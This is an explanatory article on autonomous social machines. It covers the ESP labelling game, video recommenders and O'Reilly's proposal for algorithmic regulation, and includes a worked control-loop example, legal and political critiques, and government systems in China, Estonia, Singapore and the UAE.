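# Autonomous social machines in governance, education and public institutions

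## What is an autonomous social machine?

An autonomous social machine is a system made up of software and its many human users. It chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, and none of the users controls it. The standard example is the recommendation system of a video site. The software ranks videos and learns from what viewers choose, and the system as a whole tends to increase viewing time, regardless of what each viewer came for. Nello Cristianini, James Ladyman and Teresa Scantamburlo described this type of system, and in 2021 they predicted that it would spread from entertainment and shopping into administration, education and governance.

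The broader term, "social machine", comes from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. In *Weaving the Web* (1999), written with Mark Fischetti, he hoped for "processes in which people do the creative work and the machine does the administration". Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues kept much of that hope in *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines* (2019), which opens with Ushahidi, a website that went up within days during the violence after Kenya's 2007 election. Witnesses sent in reports by email and text message, and the site placed them on a shared map. Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues see the people in such a system as participants rather than components, because people reshape the machine as they use it and can generally leave.

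In *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo use the word "participant" less optimistically than Shadbolt and colleagues do. Their participant is a person who carries out a subtask inside the machine, and who may be neither willing nor aware. Shadbolt and colleagues doubt that the concept of a social machine adds much where people barely communicate with one another and may not know that they are taking part. A video recommender comes close to this description, and it is the case that interests Cristianini and colleagues most.

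### The definitions

Several ordinary words have a technical meaning here, and a weaker one than they have in conversation.

An agent is any system that can act on its surroundings, so that something in them depends on which action it takes. Organisms, devices and organisations all qualify. An agent is autonomous if its internal state determines which action it takes, in a way that depends on its present and past interactions with its surroundings. It is heteronomous if someone or something outside it chooses its actions. A thermostat is autonomous in this sense because it selects between two actions according to the room temperature. An assembly-line worker who follows exact instructions is heteronomous, and so is an excavator, though the excavator and its driver together are autonomous.

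A goal-driven agent is an autonomous agent whose behaviour an observer can model as choosing actions by their expected utility. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *s*, of *P(s | a)* × *U(s)*, where *P(s | a)* is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action and *U(s)* is the outcome's value. The agent need not calculate this sum or find the best action. Cristianini and colleagues require only that, on average, it does better than random choice at bringing about some outcome, which is its goal. The same behaviour can be goal-driven in one environment but not in another, and nothing can be goal-driven where actions have purely random effects.

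Under these definitions, a system's autonomy does not depend on who set its goal. Cristianini and colleagues compare such systems to eels, which all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, though each finds its way according to its own situation. Likewise, a company can decide what its recommender maximises and still leave every recommendation to the system.

A social machine is a machine in which people and technical parts interact through a structured interface to perform a task that no part could perform alone. Assembly lines, bureaucracies, auctions and elections are all social machines, and their interface can be as simple as a paper form or a ballot. The interface limits participants' options so that the rest of the machine can handle large numbers of people without knowing anything about them beyond the options they choose. Uber's dispatch software, for example, gives a passenger the same service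 whether a person or a robot drives. Cristianini and colleagues call the behaviour of single participants the micro level and the behaviour of the whole system the macro level. Either level can be autonomous or heteronomous, independently of the other.

### The ESP game

The ESP game, an online guessing game from Carnegie Mellon University, shows how a task can get done at the macro level without anyone at the micro level attempting it. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, by von Ahn and Dabbish, describes the game as a way to collect descriptions of images on the web, which computers of the time could not produce and people found tedious to write. The game pairs strangers at random and shows both the same picture. The players cannot communicate. Each types words until both have typed the same one, then they score points and move to the next picture. They can play up to fifteen pictures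 in two and a half minutes.

The two players only have to type the same word, and nobody asks them to describe the picture. Because the picture is the only thing they share, the best way to score is to type the word a stranger would most probably think of on seeing it, which is usually a good label. The software stores that word and bans it when the picture appears again, which pushes the next pair towards something more specific.

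Between August and December 2003, 13,630 people played the game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. More than 80 per cent played on more than one date, and 33 played over a thousand games each. The labels also described the images well. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed twenty images, each with six labels from the game, to fifteen people who had not played it. On average, these raters said they would use about five of the six labels to describe the image to someone who could not see it, and they judged fewer than 2 per cent of the labels irrelevant. These tests were small and run by the game's own inventors, but they are enough to establish that people describe images when they play for points.

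Von Ahn and Dabbish measured a rate of 3.89 labels a minute for each pair of players. From this they calculated that 5,000 people playing the game around the clock could, in 31 days, put one label on each of the 425 million images Google then indexed. Cristianini and colleagues write that experiments showed 5,000 people labelling more than 400 million images in a month, but no such experiment took place.

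A player's experience shows the difference between the two levels. A reporter for Science News found it hard to stop playing the game and kept hoping to rise on the list of top players, while the labels were useful to other people. Google licensed the game for its Image Labeler, according to a remark by von Ahn that the blogger Messina reproduced.

It is less clear whether the original game was itself an autonomous agent. Cristianini and colleagues say that it could easily become one if the software selected players and images to get as many photographs labelled as possible. The 2003 version mostly drew its pictures at random, but it did respond slightly to its own history by adjusting the taboo words to what earlier pairs had agreed on.

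### A video recommender, and a contrast

The recommender is the clearer case. It uses collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will choose from the choices of many others. In rough outline, YouTube's software offers a viewer a handful of videos, and the viewer clicks one. The software records the click, the videos passed over, the time spent watching and the time since the last visit, and uses this data to revise its estimates of both the viewer and the videos. The revised estimates shape what it offers next, to this viewer and to others.

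Each click therefore gets the viewer a video and also trains the system, because viewers cannot use the recommendations without revealing their preferences. Some offers serve to gather information, for instance by comparing how people respond to two versions of a page, so not every offer is simply the software's best prediction of what viewers will like.

According to Cristianini and colleagues, the system that selects videos for viewers works to maximise clicks and expected watching time. No planner decides which video a given person sees. Viewers want entertainment or information, and quite possibly want to spend as little time as possible getting it. The designers may have hoped for something different, such as helping people find worthwhile material.

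Amazon's Mechanical Turk has as much software and as many people, but it is a different kind of system. It is an online marketplace for small paid tasks, such as tagging photographs or typing up handwritten receipts. A customer writes the instructions and sets the payment and the time allowed. The platform distributes the work, and the workers follow the instructions. The customer, who is outside the system, chooses the actions at both levels.

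| | Participants | Whole system | What participants are after | What the whole tends towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Heteronomous | Heteronomous | Payment | Whatever task the customer has set |
| ESP game | Autonomous | Easily made autonomous | Points and fun | Better-labelled images |
| YouTube recommender | Autonomous | Autonomous | Entertainment or information | More clicks and watching time |

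The ratings in the table come from Cristianini and colleagues and describe roles inside a machine, not people. Mechanical Turk gives its workers no way to talk to one another, but Shadbolt and colleagues describe several forums that the workers set up themselves, and a tool called Turkopticon that they use to rate the customers who hire them.

### Why read a goal from effects?

Every bidder in an eBay auction wants to pay little and to hide the most they would pay, but the rules still identify the bidder willing to pay the most. Cristianini and colleagues compare this with Adam Smith's invisible hand, and note that designers can sometimes use mechanism design, a branch of game theory, to choose rules that produce a particular result. The auction's result comes from the rules and the bidders together, and no bidder intends it.

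The reason for looking at effects is that a system's behaviour may match neither the various goals of its participants nor those of its designers. Cristianini and colleagues therefore adopt Stafford Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer was a British management consultant and a specialist in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. In *What is cybernetics?*, an address at the University of Valladolid, Beer (2002) presented the slogan as a plain fact and a better starting point than anyone's good intentions. He had used the phrase since the 1970s. One of his early examples was a car company that moved spare parts between garages so slowly that, for him as a customer, it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He granted that the example was a little absurd, and that it is the observer who attributes a purpose to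 a system.

Popular versions of the slogan tend to omit that qualification. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, advises starting by assuming that a system's outputs are precisely what it was designed to produce. Scott Alexander criticized this way of thinking in 2025 on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He points out that New York's buses emit a lot of carbon dioxide, but that is not their purpose. Similarly, a cancer hospital that cures two-thirds of its patients aims to cure all of them, but cancer is hard to cure. He argues that the slogan removes the distinction between a purpose, a side effect and a failure, and that in practice people use it to pick the worst thing a system does and accuse someone of intending it.

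The objection succeeds against Dash's version and in part against that of Cristianini and colleagues. They write at one point that a system's goal is the actual direction in which it moves, and on that wording alone, the exhaust fumes might count as a goal. Their formal definition is narrower, because it requires choices that do better than chance at reaching some outcome. They also quote the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who treated goal-seeking as behaviour that is stable around a state of equilibrium. This suggests that we can tell goals from side effects by disturbing the system and seeing what it restores. If a city replaced its diesel buses with electric ones, emissions would fall and nothing in the bus network would push them back up. If viewers tire of one kind of video, a recommender's rankings shift towards whatever now holds their attention, so watching time is a goal in this sense.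 Spreading false stories is usually not a goal of a system that maximises clicks, even if it does a lot of harm.

"Goal" here describes a regular tendency and implies no wish, plan or malice. In *Astral Codex Ten*'s "Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID", Alexander accepted that talk of purpose makes sense for an undesigned system with no humans in it. That concession does not cover a recommender, which has both designers and humans, but his defence of ordinary purposes may apply. He argues that it is useful to say that Iran's intelligence service aims to stop Israeli infiltration, even though it keeps failing, because anyone who assumes that aim will predict the service's behaviour better. Ascribing the goal of watching time to a recommender is useful for the same reason. The word "goal" is still risky in public argument, where people can easily mistake a statement about a tendency for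 an accusation.

### The prediction, and a test for cases

Cristianini and colleagues took almost all their examples from entertainment and commerce. *Social Machinery and Intelligence* says only that one could now imagine such systems "one day" in governance, education and other institutional roles. By 2021 they called it likely that administration, education and governance would use them. In support, they cited Alan Turing's 1948 remark that the limited machinery of the past had led people to think machines were fit only for repetitive jobs. They also cited existing proposals for algorithmic regulation, the automatic steering of people's behaviour by continuous measurement. Their argument is by analogy, and they gave no date or estimate of how far the change would go.

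Checking the prediction requires a way to recognise an autonomous social machine, since a public body can buy a great deal of software without running one. Whether a system qualifies depends a good deal on where one draws its boundary, as Cristianini stresses in *Social Machines*, a chapter of his book *The Shortcut*. A system must pass all three tests that follow from the definitions.

1. **Do people's actions form part of the mechanism?** A recommender without viewers has nothing to learn from and soon nothing useful to offer. An AI agent that reads an application and issues a permit acts on people, but the applicants are not working parts of it.

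2. **Does the system choose its actions in pursuit of a goal?** An online tax form that applies a fixed schedule fails here, even with millions of users. So does Mechanical Turk, because the customer specifies the work. If an official weighs each recommendation and decides independently, the choice lies with the official, and the software only advises.

3. **Is it beyond any participant's control?** One viewer cannot set what a video site recommends to everyone else. Groups are harder to exclude. ESP players could have agreed to type "a" for every picture, and von Ahn and Dabbish planned for this with random pairing, recorded partners and a watch for sudden drops in the time that pairs took to agree. Cristianini and colleagues regard a system that its participants can hijack as a faulty one that has lost its autonomy. The operator's power to set the goal does not count against a system, so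 long as the system still selects the actions.

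## How would such a system govern people?

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher and investor, made the fullest proposal for governing people in this way. In *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter of the 2013 book *Beyond Transparency*, he argued that governments should regulate much as a search engine fights spam. They should decide what result they want, measure continuously whether they are getting it, and let software change the rules when they are not. He called this algorithmic regulation. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, asked what parts a society would need to carry out the proposal and what might follow if it did.

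### O'Reilly's proposal

O'Reilly sets four requirements: a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is being achieved, algorithms that adjust to new data, and a periodic, deeper check on whether the algorithms themselves are correct. Cristianini and Scantamburlo's summary of the proposal omits the periodic check, without which a badly tuned system can do a lot of damage.

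Under this scheme, laws would state goals, rights, authorities and limits in terms broad enough to last. Regulations would be more like computer code, which programmers revise whenever it stops working. O'Reilly complains that existing rules stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. A former chief information officer of Honolulu told him about a change that colleagues said was against the law. When the officer asked to see the law, it turned out to be a policy that an official had introduced twenty years earlier.

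The chapter's examples differ widely in how much they leave to software. O'Reilly's best existing case is a central bank, which has clear aims, publishes its measurements and has officials adjust the money supply when it misses those aims. Another example is simple bookkeeping. A government job-search site for veterans cost $5 million a year and had a couple of hundred users, but nobody routinely calculated the cost per user. More ambitiously, he imagines a speed limit that changes with traffic and weather, and tolls that follow actual congestion.

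Taxis are the example closest to a social machine. Uber and similar services ask passengers to rate their drivers, and remove drivers with poor ratings. O'Reilly claims that reputation does more for the passenger than any amount of government regulation. He adds that services such as Lyft, which let people give rides in their own cars, have replaced regulation with reputation altogether, "seemingly with no ill effect". He relies on users' experience and gives no figures on safety or service. A passenger can tell whether a driver was polite and took a sensible route, but not whether the brakes are worn, so ratings can replace inspection only for what customers can see. Another of O'Reilly's examples fits this limit better because it keeps the inspectors. San Francisco and the review site Yelp worked with the non-profit Code for America to show health-inspection results next to diners' reviews.

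### The parts and where they already exist

Cristianini and Scantamburlo conclude that all the building blocks already exist, mostly in business. The system they describe has six main parts, each feeding the next. The search-engine example in the last row is O'Reilly's.

| Part | What enters | What leaves | A commercial system that does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal identifier | A person who registers or signs in | One account that ties later records together | Customer-management databases |
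| Linked data | Records from separate organisations | A single file on the person | Credit bureaus |
| Sensors and ratings | The person's conduct | Measurements, and other people's judgements | Uber, with phone sensors and passengers' stars |
| Score | The file, the measurements and the ratings | A number or grade | FICO credit scores |
| Incentive | The score | A reward or a penalty | Handy, a household-services app that can cut off workers below a minimum rating |
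| Adjustment | The gap between the result and the target | A changed incentive or rule | Google, which demotes search results that users quickly abandon |

The inputs to a score determine what people do to raise it. The FICO score, which American lenders use, is based 35 per cent on payment history, 30 per cent on the amount owed and 15 per cent on the length of the credit history. People improve it by paying on time and borrowing less. Some technology companies, including the Alibaba affiliate Sesame Credit, also use online shopping and social connections in scores that they claim measure creditworthiness. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite a commentator who argued that these scores encourage nearly opposite habits, because they reward people for buying through the platform and for having highly rated friends.

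### Reputation and recommendation

A video site and a taxi app both turn users' reactions into scores, but they use the scores for different purposes. The video site's recommendation score estimates how much a particular person will like a particular item. It is based on the reactions of similar users, so the same film can score high for one viewer and low for another. The taxi app's reputation score is a judgement of one person or business by everyone who has dealt with them. Everyone sees the same number, and it is used to enforce a standard. Cristianini and Scantamburlo take this distinction from the computer scientist Audun Jøsang and his colleagues, who call reputation systems a form of "collaborative sanctioning".

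A recommender of this kind treats its users' ratings as sincere, since users who misreport their tastes mostly spoil their own recommendations. In a reputation system, however, people can gain by inflating their own standing or misreporting others', so the system needs defences against false ratings. A public version would need stronger defences, since more would depend on the result.

Reputation scores can change behaviour because they affect what people can get. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite a finding that eBay's top-rated sellers can get about 3 per cent more for the same item. Sociologists call it "reactivity" when people change their conduct because someone measures or ranks them. Reactivity is a problem for statisticians because it distorts their measurements, but algorithmic regulation depends on it, since scores govern people by changing how they behave.

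### The control loop

O'Reilly's scheme is what engineers would call a control loop, in which a controller measures the state of something, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this by switching a boiler on or off. A system that governs people cannot control them so directly, so it changes an incentive and relies on them to respond.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo mention a real scheme of this general kind in the Dutch city of Enschede, which invested 36 million euros in an app that builds personal mobility profiles and rewards people for cycling or walking. An invented city with a simpler scheme lets the reader follow the arithmetic.

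Suppose that drivers make 100,000 trips at peak hours, and the city wants 80,000. It pays registered drivers a reward of *c* euros for leaving the car at home. Each extra euro removes 2,000 trips, so the number of peak trips, in thousands, is

*x* = 100 − 2*c*.

After each round the software counts the trips and updates the reward:

new *c* = *c* + *k*(*x* − 80).

If there are too many trips, the reward rises, and if there are too few, it falls. The number *k*, which engineers call the gain, sets how strongly the software reacts to a given error. The right reward is 10 euros, which the software has to find by trial.

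The error is *x* − 80, which equals 20 − 2*c*. When the reward rises by *k* times the error, the number of trips falls by 2*k* times the error. Hence

new error = (1 − 2*k*) × old error.

With *k* = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.5, so the error halves each round. With *k* = 1.1, the multiplier is −1.2, so the error changes sign and grows by a fifth each round.

| Round | Reward, *k* = 0.25 | Trips (thousands) | Reward, *k* = 1.1 | Trips (thousands) |
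|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 90 | 22 | 56 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 85 | −4.40 | 108.8 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 82.5 | 27.28 | 45.4 |

In the right-hand columns, the software first pays far too much and removes 44,000 trips, more than twice the city's target of 20,000. It then overcorrects so far that the reward becomes a charge of 4.40 euros for staying at home, and traffic ends up worse than before the scheme began. The two cases have the same drivers, target and trip counter, and differ only in the gain. The software corrects in the right direction every time.

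The error shrinks only if *k* lies between 0 and 1, and that range depends on how strongly people respond. If the city chooses *k* = 0.8, the multiplier is −0.6 and the scheme settles after some swings. If drivers later become more responsive, so that each euro removes 3,000 trips instead of 2,000, the multiplier becomes 1 − 3 × 0.8 = −1.4 and the swings grow. The same *k* is now too high, although the software has not changed. O'Reilly's periodic review of the algorithms is meant to catch this kind of fault, since the update rule does not check whether *k* is still suitable.

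This simple scheme meets the definition of an autonomous social machine because drivers' trips are part of how it works, it selects each new reward to reach a target, and no driver controls it. The city still sets the target and the gain.

A real society would have many such loops, and they would affect one another. Cristianini and Scantamburlo think that separate loops and scores might be safer and more stable than one general score, because linking everything creates interactions that nobody has studied. For example, if a person's score depended partly on their friends' scores, people would have a reason to avoid anyone with a low score, who would then lose contacts and opportunities and could see their score fall further. This loop would enlarge small differences between people, whereas the traffic scheme with *k* = 0.25 shrinks any difference from its target. Cristianini and Scantamburlo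 predict this from the structure of such systems, as they had no national scoring system of this type to observe.

### From a shop to a state

Cristianini and Scantamburlo describe a public version of a loyalty scheme that would enrol everyone automatically, as part of being a citizen. People could not simply decline it as they can a shop's loyalty card, so the system's designers could not take continued use as a sign of approval.

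A public system could also affect people's access to benefits, schools or travel, which is more serious than the income an eBay seller loses from a poor rating. China's national blacklists have already kept people off high-speed trains, though they do not use a score.

Competition would disappear too. O'Reilly responds to the worry that Google might abuse its power by arguing that users can judge the results for themselves and that a biased search engine would lose customers to Bing. Citizens cannot switch to another tax office. In place of competition, O'Reilly proposes that governments test results against the original goal and make the data behind decisions auditable and, where possible, public. He also wants strict limits on reusing data, since he regards "mission creep" as a real risk. For instance, a speed-monitoring system need not store a car's location while the driver keeps to the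 limit. These protections are sensible, but limits on data do not correct a badly chosen goal, and testing results against the original goal assumes that the goal was right.

The contrast between companies and the state can be overstated. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer on Schufa, a German credit score that covers three-quarters of the population and that people need when they rent a home or borrow money. It may be nearly as hard to avoid as a public system. A democratic state also answers to voters and courts in a way that a company does not. The law holds the public sector to higher standards of legitimacy because the state alone may lawfully use force. In *Algorithmic regulation*, Ulbricht and Yeung (2021) ask whether the state can still meet those standards while it depends on private companies for its digital systems.

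### The case for it

O'Reilly's strongest point is about speed. After the investment frauds of Bernie Madoff and Allen Stanford, the US Securities and Exchange Commission introduced models that flag hedge funds whose returns are suspiciously better than those of similar funds. Investigators still have to go through a long process of inquiry and negotiation with each flagged fund. Google, by contrast, changes its ranking rules soon after it detects a new kind of spam, and the change affects all the spammers at once. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the regulator, because losing a search ranking is much less serious than a finding of fraud, and part of the regulator's delay comes from giving the accused a chance to answer.

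The system could also adapt to conditions that rule-makers did not foresee, and it might need fewer written rules. O'Reilly says that the law behind the interstate highways ran to 29 pages in 1956, while the recent health reform took nearly 2,000. But he also says that technology can reduce regulation while "increasing the amount of oversight", so people might be measured much more even if they had fewer rules to read.

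In *Algorithmic Regulation* (2017), a collection by Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken of the London School of Economics consider whether algorithms could also make regulators harder to deceive. Organisations that know which few indicators a regulator watches can manipulate them. This is harder when the regulator can process large and varied flows of data and check organisations in less predictable ways. Lodge and Mennicken weigh this advantage against increased surveillance and new opportunities for automated accounts to feed in false data. They also report that work by Alex Griffiths and colleagues found that algorithms do not necessarily improve regulators' predictions about complex organisations. The benefit is thus plausible for simple, countable outcomes but doubtful for something like the quality of a hospital.

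### Does it hide political conflict?

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov replied to O'Reilly within a year in *The rise of data and the death of politics* (Morozov, 2014). He accepts that algorithmic regulation could make enforcing existing laws more efficient, but objects that it treats disagreement as a lack of data. It starts from outcomes everyone wants, such as health, education and security, and skips the argument about whether the market or the state should provide them, even though that choice affects what people end up with.

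O'Reilly's test is whether a system works as expected, and Morozov would also ask whom it works for. His example is the Italian *redditometro*, a tool that compares what people spend with the income they declare. It may catch a shopkeeper who hides earnings, but it does nothing about very rich families who move money offshore or get exemptions written into the law. He also cites a 2013 report by Westminster council and a think tank that proposed linking housing and council benefits to gym visits. Such a scheme measures the claimant's behaviour and treats it as the cause of poor health, because a sensor can count steps but cannot measure the influence of food companies or class.

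The invented traffic scheme has the same problem. Somebody has to decide that 80,000 trips is the right number. The reward goes to people who can easily stay at home, while a nurse on an early shift gets nothing and may help pay for it through taxes. The trip counter counts optional and necessary trips alike. A perfectly tuned loop would reach the target even if nobody had decided whether the scheme was fair.

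O'Reilly could reply that his chapter leaves the goals, rights and limits to legislatures. A city council could publicly debate the target and any exemptions for shift workers, then instruct the software accordingly. His central-bank example also shows that people can accept an institution while disagreeing with its individual decisions. This reply works where the public can agree on an outcome and measure it. It works less well for "wicked problems", in which people hold competing values. McCormick asked O'Reilly on Twitter in 2014 whether such problems rule out the deep understanding of the outcome that the scheme requires.

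The legal scholar Karen Yeung brought the idea into the study of regulation and defined it more broadly than O'Reilly did. *Algorithmic regulation* (Yeung, 2018) applies the term to any decision-making system that manages risk or alters behaviour by continually generating knowledge from data about what it regulates. Yeung classifies these systems by how they set standards, monitor conduct and enforce the standards. People can reasonably disagree about where to set the standard, whom to monitor and what to do to those who fall short.

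Ulbricht and Yeung later rejected the belief that digital systems offer easy and politically neutral solutions to complex social problems. They point to the contact-tracing apps of the COVID-19 pandemic, which did much less to reduce infection than their promoters had expected. This is good evidence that digital solutions aren't easy, but it has little bearing on whether they are neutral. They also cite a 2019 report by Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, which is more relevant to neutrality. Alston found that governments presented digital welfare systems as modernisation while reducing the number of people who received support and imposing harsher penalties. Most of these systems were probably ordinary automation and not social machines, but they show how governments can introduce a contested policy through a technical project.

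One remedy is to require a public justification for each system as well as for the law behind it. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that this is useful even when a democratic legislature has already approved the governing rules, because legislators cannot foresee how a particular system will develop, and because having to account for the system forces its operator to state its goals fully. This would make the choice of target public, though it would not make people agree about it.

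### Does it weaken the rule of law?

In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that the rule of law combines predictability with contestability, the practical possibility of challenging a decision. People can plan because the text of a written law is fixed, and they can argue for another reading of it because ordinary language is never completely precise. An independent court then settles the dispute, so the government does not judge its own rules. Software needs a single precise meaning before it can run, so whoever writes it chooses an interpretation before the person affected can argue for a different one. Hildebrandt fears this will move societies from the rule of law to rule by law, in which governments impose their own reading.

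She writes about computational law, such as software that predicts court judgments, and does not discuss scores for citizens, but her argument applies at least as strongly to a control loop. A fixed computer rule is hard to argue with but predictable. In the traffic scheme the reward itself changes every round, so a driver who plans around 5 euros may find it is now 7.50, or a charge. An ordinary legal challenge also needs a decision and a reason, and here the reason for the new figure is that too many other people drove last month.

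Publishing the formula would help people to plan and object, but also to manipulate the system. Cristianini and Scantamburlo raise this dilemma without resolving it. It is less serious for a trip counter than for a score built from many signals, because the simplest way to lower an accurate trip count is to make fewer trips.

Hildebrandt wants governments to build opposing power into such technology, so that people's protection does not depend on the goodwill of the developer or user. She does not conclude that governments should avoid it. In *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018), she calls one version of this "agonistic machine learning", in which people can challenge a system's design and outputs through adversarial questioning, though this is more a principle than a working design.

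Other lawyers look to existing institutions. Under administrative law, courts review the acts of public bodies. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, thinks this law can control automated decisions if it becomes more sophisticated about problems such as opacity and errors that repeat at scale. Her conclusion concerns decisions by public authorities, so it would apply more easily to a refused benefit than to a gradual change in everyone's incentives.

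British financial regulators have been experimenting with turning parts of their rulebooks into code that computers can execute, partly because they believed this would remove the need for human interpretation. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* (Georgosouli, 2023) argues for keeping human interpretation, partly because much of a rulebook does not translate well into code and machines have trouble reasoning by analogy. Newer AI models may be better at analogy. But the paper also argues that human deliberation over what a rule means is part of what makes a regulator legitimate, and that argument would still apply if the software improved.

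## How far have governments gone?

China, Estonia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Albania have each built or promised some part of an autonomous social machine. None of their best-known systems clearly passes all three tests.

China keeps national blacklists of people who fail to meet certain legal duties, and one of its counties, Suining, gave residents points for good conduct. Estonia and Singapore link government records about each person. The UAE is introducing AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Albania has made a chatbot called Diella a government minister.

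| System | Are people's actions part of the mechanism? | Does it choose its actions in pursuit of a goal? | Is it beyond participants' control? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's national blacklists, as of 2019 | Yes | No, it applies listed penalties | No, officials decide | A bureaucracy with shared records |
| Suining's points scheme | Yes | No, the deductions were fixed | No, officials changed the rules | A bureaucracy with a score |
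| Estonia's linked records | No | No | No | A data exchange |
| Singapore's "anticipatory" services | In traffic management | Not clear | Not clear | Mostly ordinary automation |
| The UAE's first four federal agents | No | No, they support staff | No, staff decide | AI assistance |
| Abu Dhabi's AutoGov | No | Yes, much as a thermostat does | No, each user sets its limits | An AI agent |
| Diella as announced in 2025 | Yes, through bids | Possibly | That was the intention | A tendering system run by AI |
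| Diella in late 2026 | No | No | No | A chatbot, with procurement tools planned |

The Chinese systems pass the first test because officials count as participants, which makes any bureaucracy a social machine. They fail the second because the systems themselves do not choose what to do.

### China's points and blacklists

In 2014, China's leadership published a plan to complete a social credit system by 2020. The idea started in finance, as a Chinese counterpart to the FICO score, and grew into a policy for promoting honest conduct generally. Cristianini and Scantamburlo, relying on the China scholar Rogier Creemers, wrote in 2019 that some local experiments used scores but the national system did not.

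Suining gave each resident 1,000 points to start with. Residents lost 50 points for a drunk-driving conviction, 35 for having a child without family-planning permission, and between 30 and 50 for failing to repay a loan. The county restored lost points after two to five years. It sorted residents into classes from A to D. Those in class A got preferential access to jobs, while those in lower classes faced closer scrutiny when they applied to join the Communist Party or the army, or applied for loans or government support, including basic welfare. State media criticised the scheme, and the county dropped the classes. The city of Rongcheng ran a similar scheme, which appeared on a list of the social credit system's main successes.

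A Suining resident with a drunk-driving conviction and a 40-point deduction for a loan default would have had 1,000 − 50 − 40 = 910 points, as would anyone else with the same record. The deduction for drunk driving stayed at 50 whether drunk driving in the county rose or fell. To become autonomous, the scheme would have needed a target, such as fewer convictions, and software authorized to change the deduction when convictions failed to fall. In Suining, officials had that authority, and they could respond to criticism in the press.

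Under the national system, authorities could put people on a blacklist for "trust-breaking acts" or on a red list for good conduct. Trust-breaking acts included tax evasion, deliberately avoiding debts, selling fake goods, false advertising and refusing military service. The penalties went far beyond the offence. People on the blacklist could lose access to senior posts in state-owned companies, flights, high-speed trains, luxury hotels and fee-paying schools for their children. They could also be prevented from buying a home or a car.

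Cristianini and Scantamburlo concluded that the systems states were developing did not match those in the private sector. Of the six parts they describe, China's national system had the identifier, the linked data and the incentive. It lacked a score, and nothing in their account suggests that it adjusted its own rules. Suining shows that adding a national score would not have made the system autonomous, because it would also have needed to revise its penalties according to how people responded to them.

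The blacklists remain harsh, and a person whom an official lists by mistake still can't take the train. But when officials write and apply the rules, critics at least know whose decision to challenge.

### Estonia and Singapore

Estonia has had the first two parts for years. Every citizen has a unique identifier, which links records in government departments, hospitals, pharmacies and schools. Estonians use the system to file taxes, pay for parking and vote. The records stay in separate databases, and a platform called X-Road carries information securely between them. Estonian law forbids organisations from setting up a separate database for information that another database already collects, so people should have to give each piece of information only once.

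The country's stated principle is that individuals own their data, but their control over it is limited. Nobody can opt out of the identity-card system. Cristianini and Scantamburlo, citing a 2017 study, found that the right to allow or refuse access applied only to health records. For other data, the main protection they found was an automatic log of every official who looks at a person's data. The log can reveal that someone looked without a good reason, but only afterwards.

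Estonia had no citizen score when Cristianini and Scantamburlo wrote, though they thought its constant collection of data could lead to a new generation of services. One proposal was to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes. Such a prediction could help a doctor without changing what the patient is allowed to do, unlike a score that governed access to services. Estonia already has the identifiers and links needed for such a score, so the remaining barrier is more political and legal than technical.

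Singapore began digitising its government in the 1980s and has since added networked sensors and AI. It aims to provide "anticipatory services", which deal with a problem before anyone reports it. Its systems detect illegal parking, manage traffic and deliver services at important moments in people's lives. Detecting illegal parking is ordinary automation, but a set of traffic lights could pass all three tests for an autonomous social machine if software retimes the signals to keep cars moving and drivers change their routes in response. The hypothetical reward scheme for drivers passes them in the same way. The definition does not specify what such a machine can give people or take away from them, although its importance depends on this.

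### What the United Arab Emirates has announced

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the official text from the Dubai Media Office, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The prime minister also predicts in the text that AI will "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time". This prediction comes closest to O'Reilly's proposal because it describes a control loop.

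The Cabinet approved a full strategy in November. According to the state news agency, in WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the strategy aims to:

- move half of government operations, services and procedures to models "supported by Agentic AI";
- train 80,000 federal employees;
- run at least 90 per cent of the AI agents on secure government infrastructure;
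- cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least half;
- improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent.

The number of trained employees is easy to check, but a 90 per cent improvement in quality means little without a starting point and a way of measuring it, and WAM gives neither. The main target is also hard to check, because procedures "supported" by AI could include both those in which software drafts a letter for an official and those in which it refuses a permit by itself. The government will assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the technology, which gives them a reason to count generously.

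Part of the change from "autonomous" in April to "supported" in November may come from translation. The Arabic version of the November announcement, WAM's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي*, translates "agentic AI" with a phrase that literally means "assistant AI". What the agents are allowed to do is better evidence of whether the government has retreated than either word.

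The Cabinet approved a shared platform, FedAI, at the same meeting. Federal bodies will use it to develop and run their agents, access AI tools through a single gateway and share what they build. Two days later, The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reported the first group of partners. FedAI is infrastructure, and its approval does not determine which decisions the agents will make.

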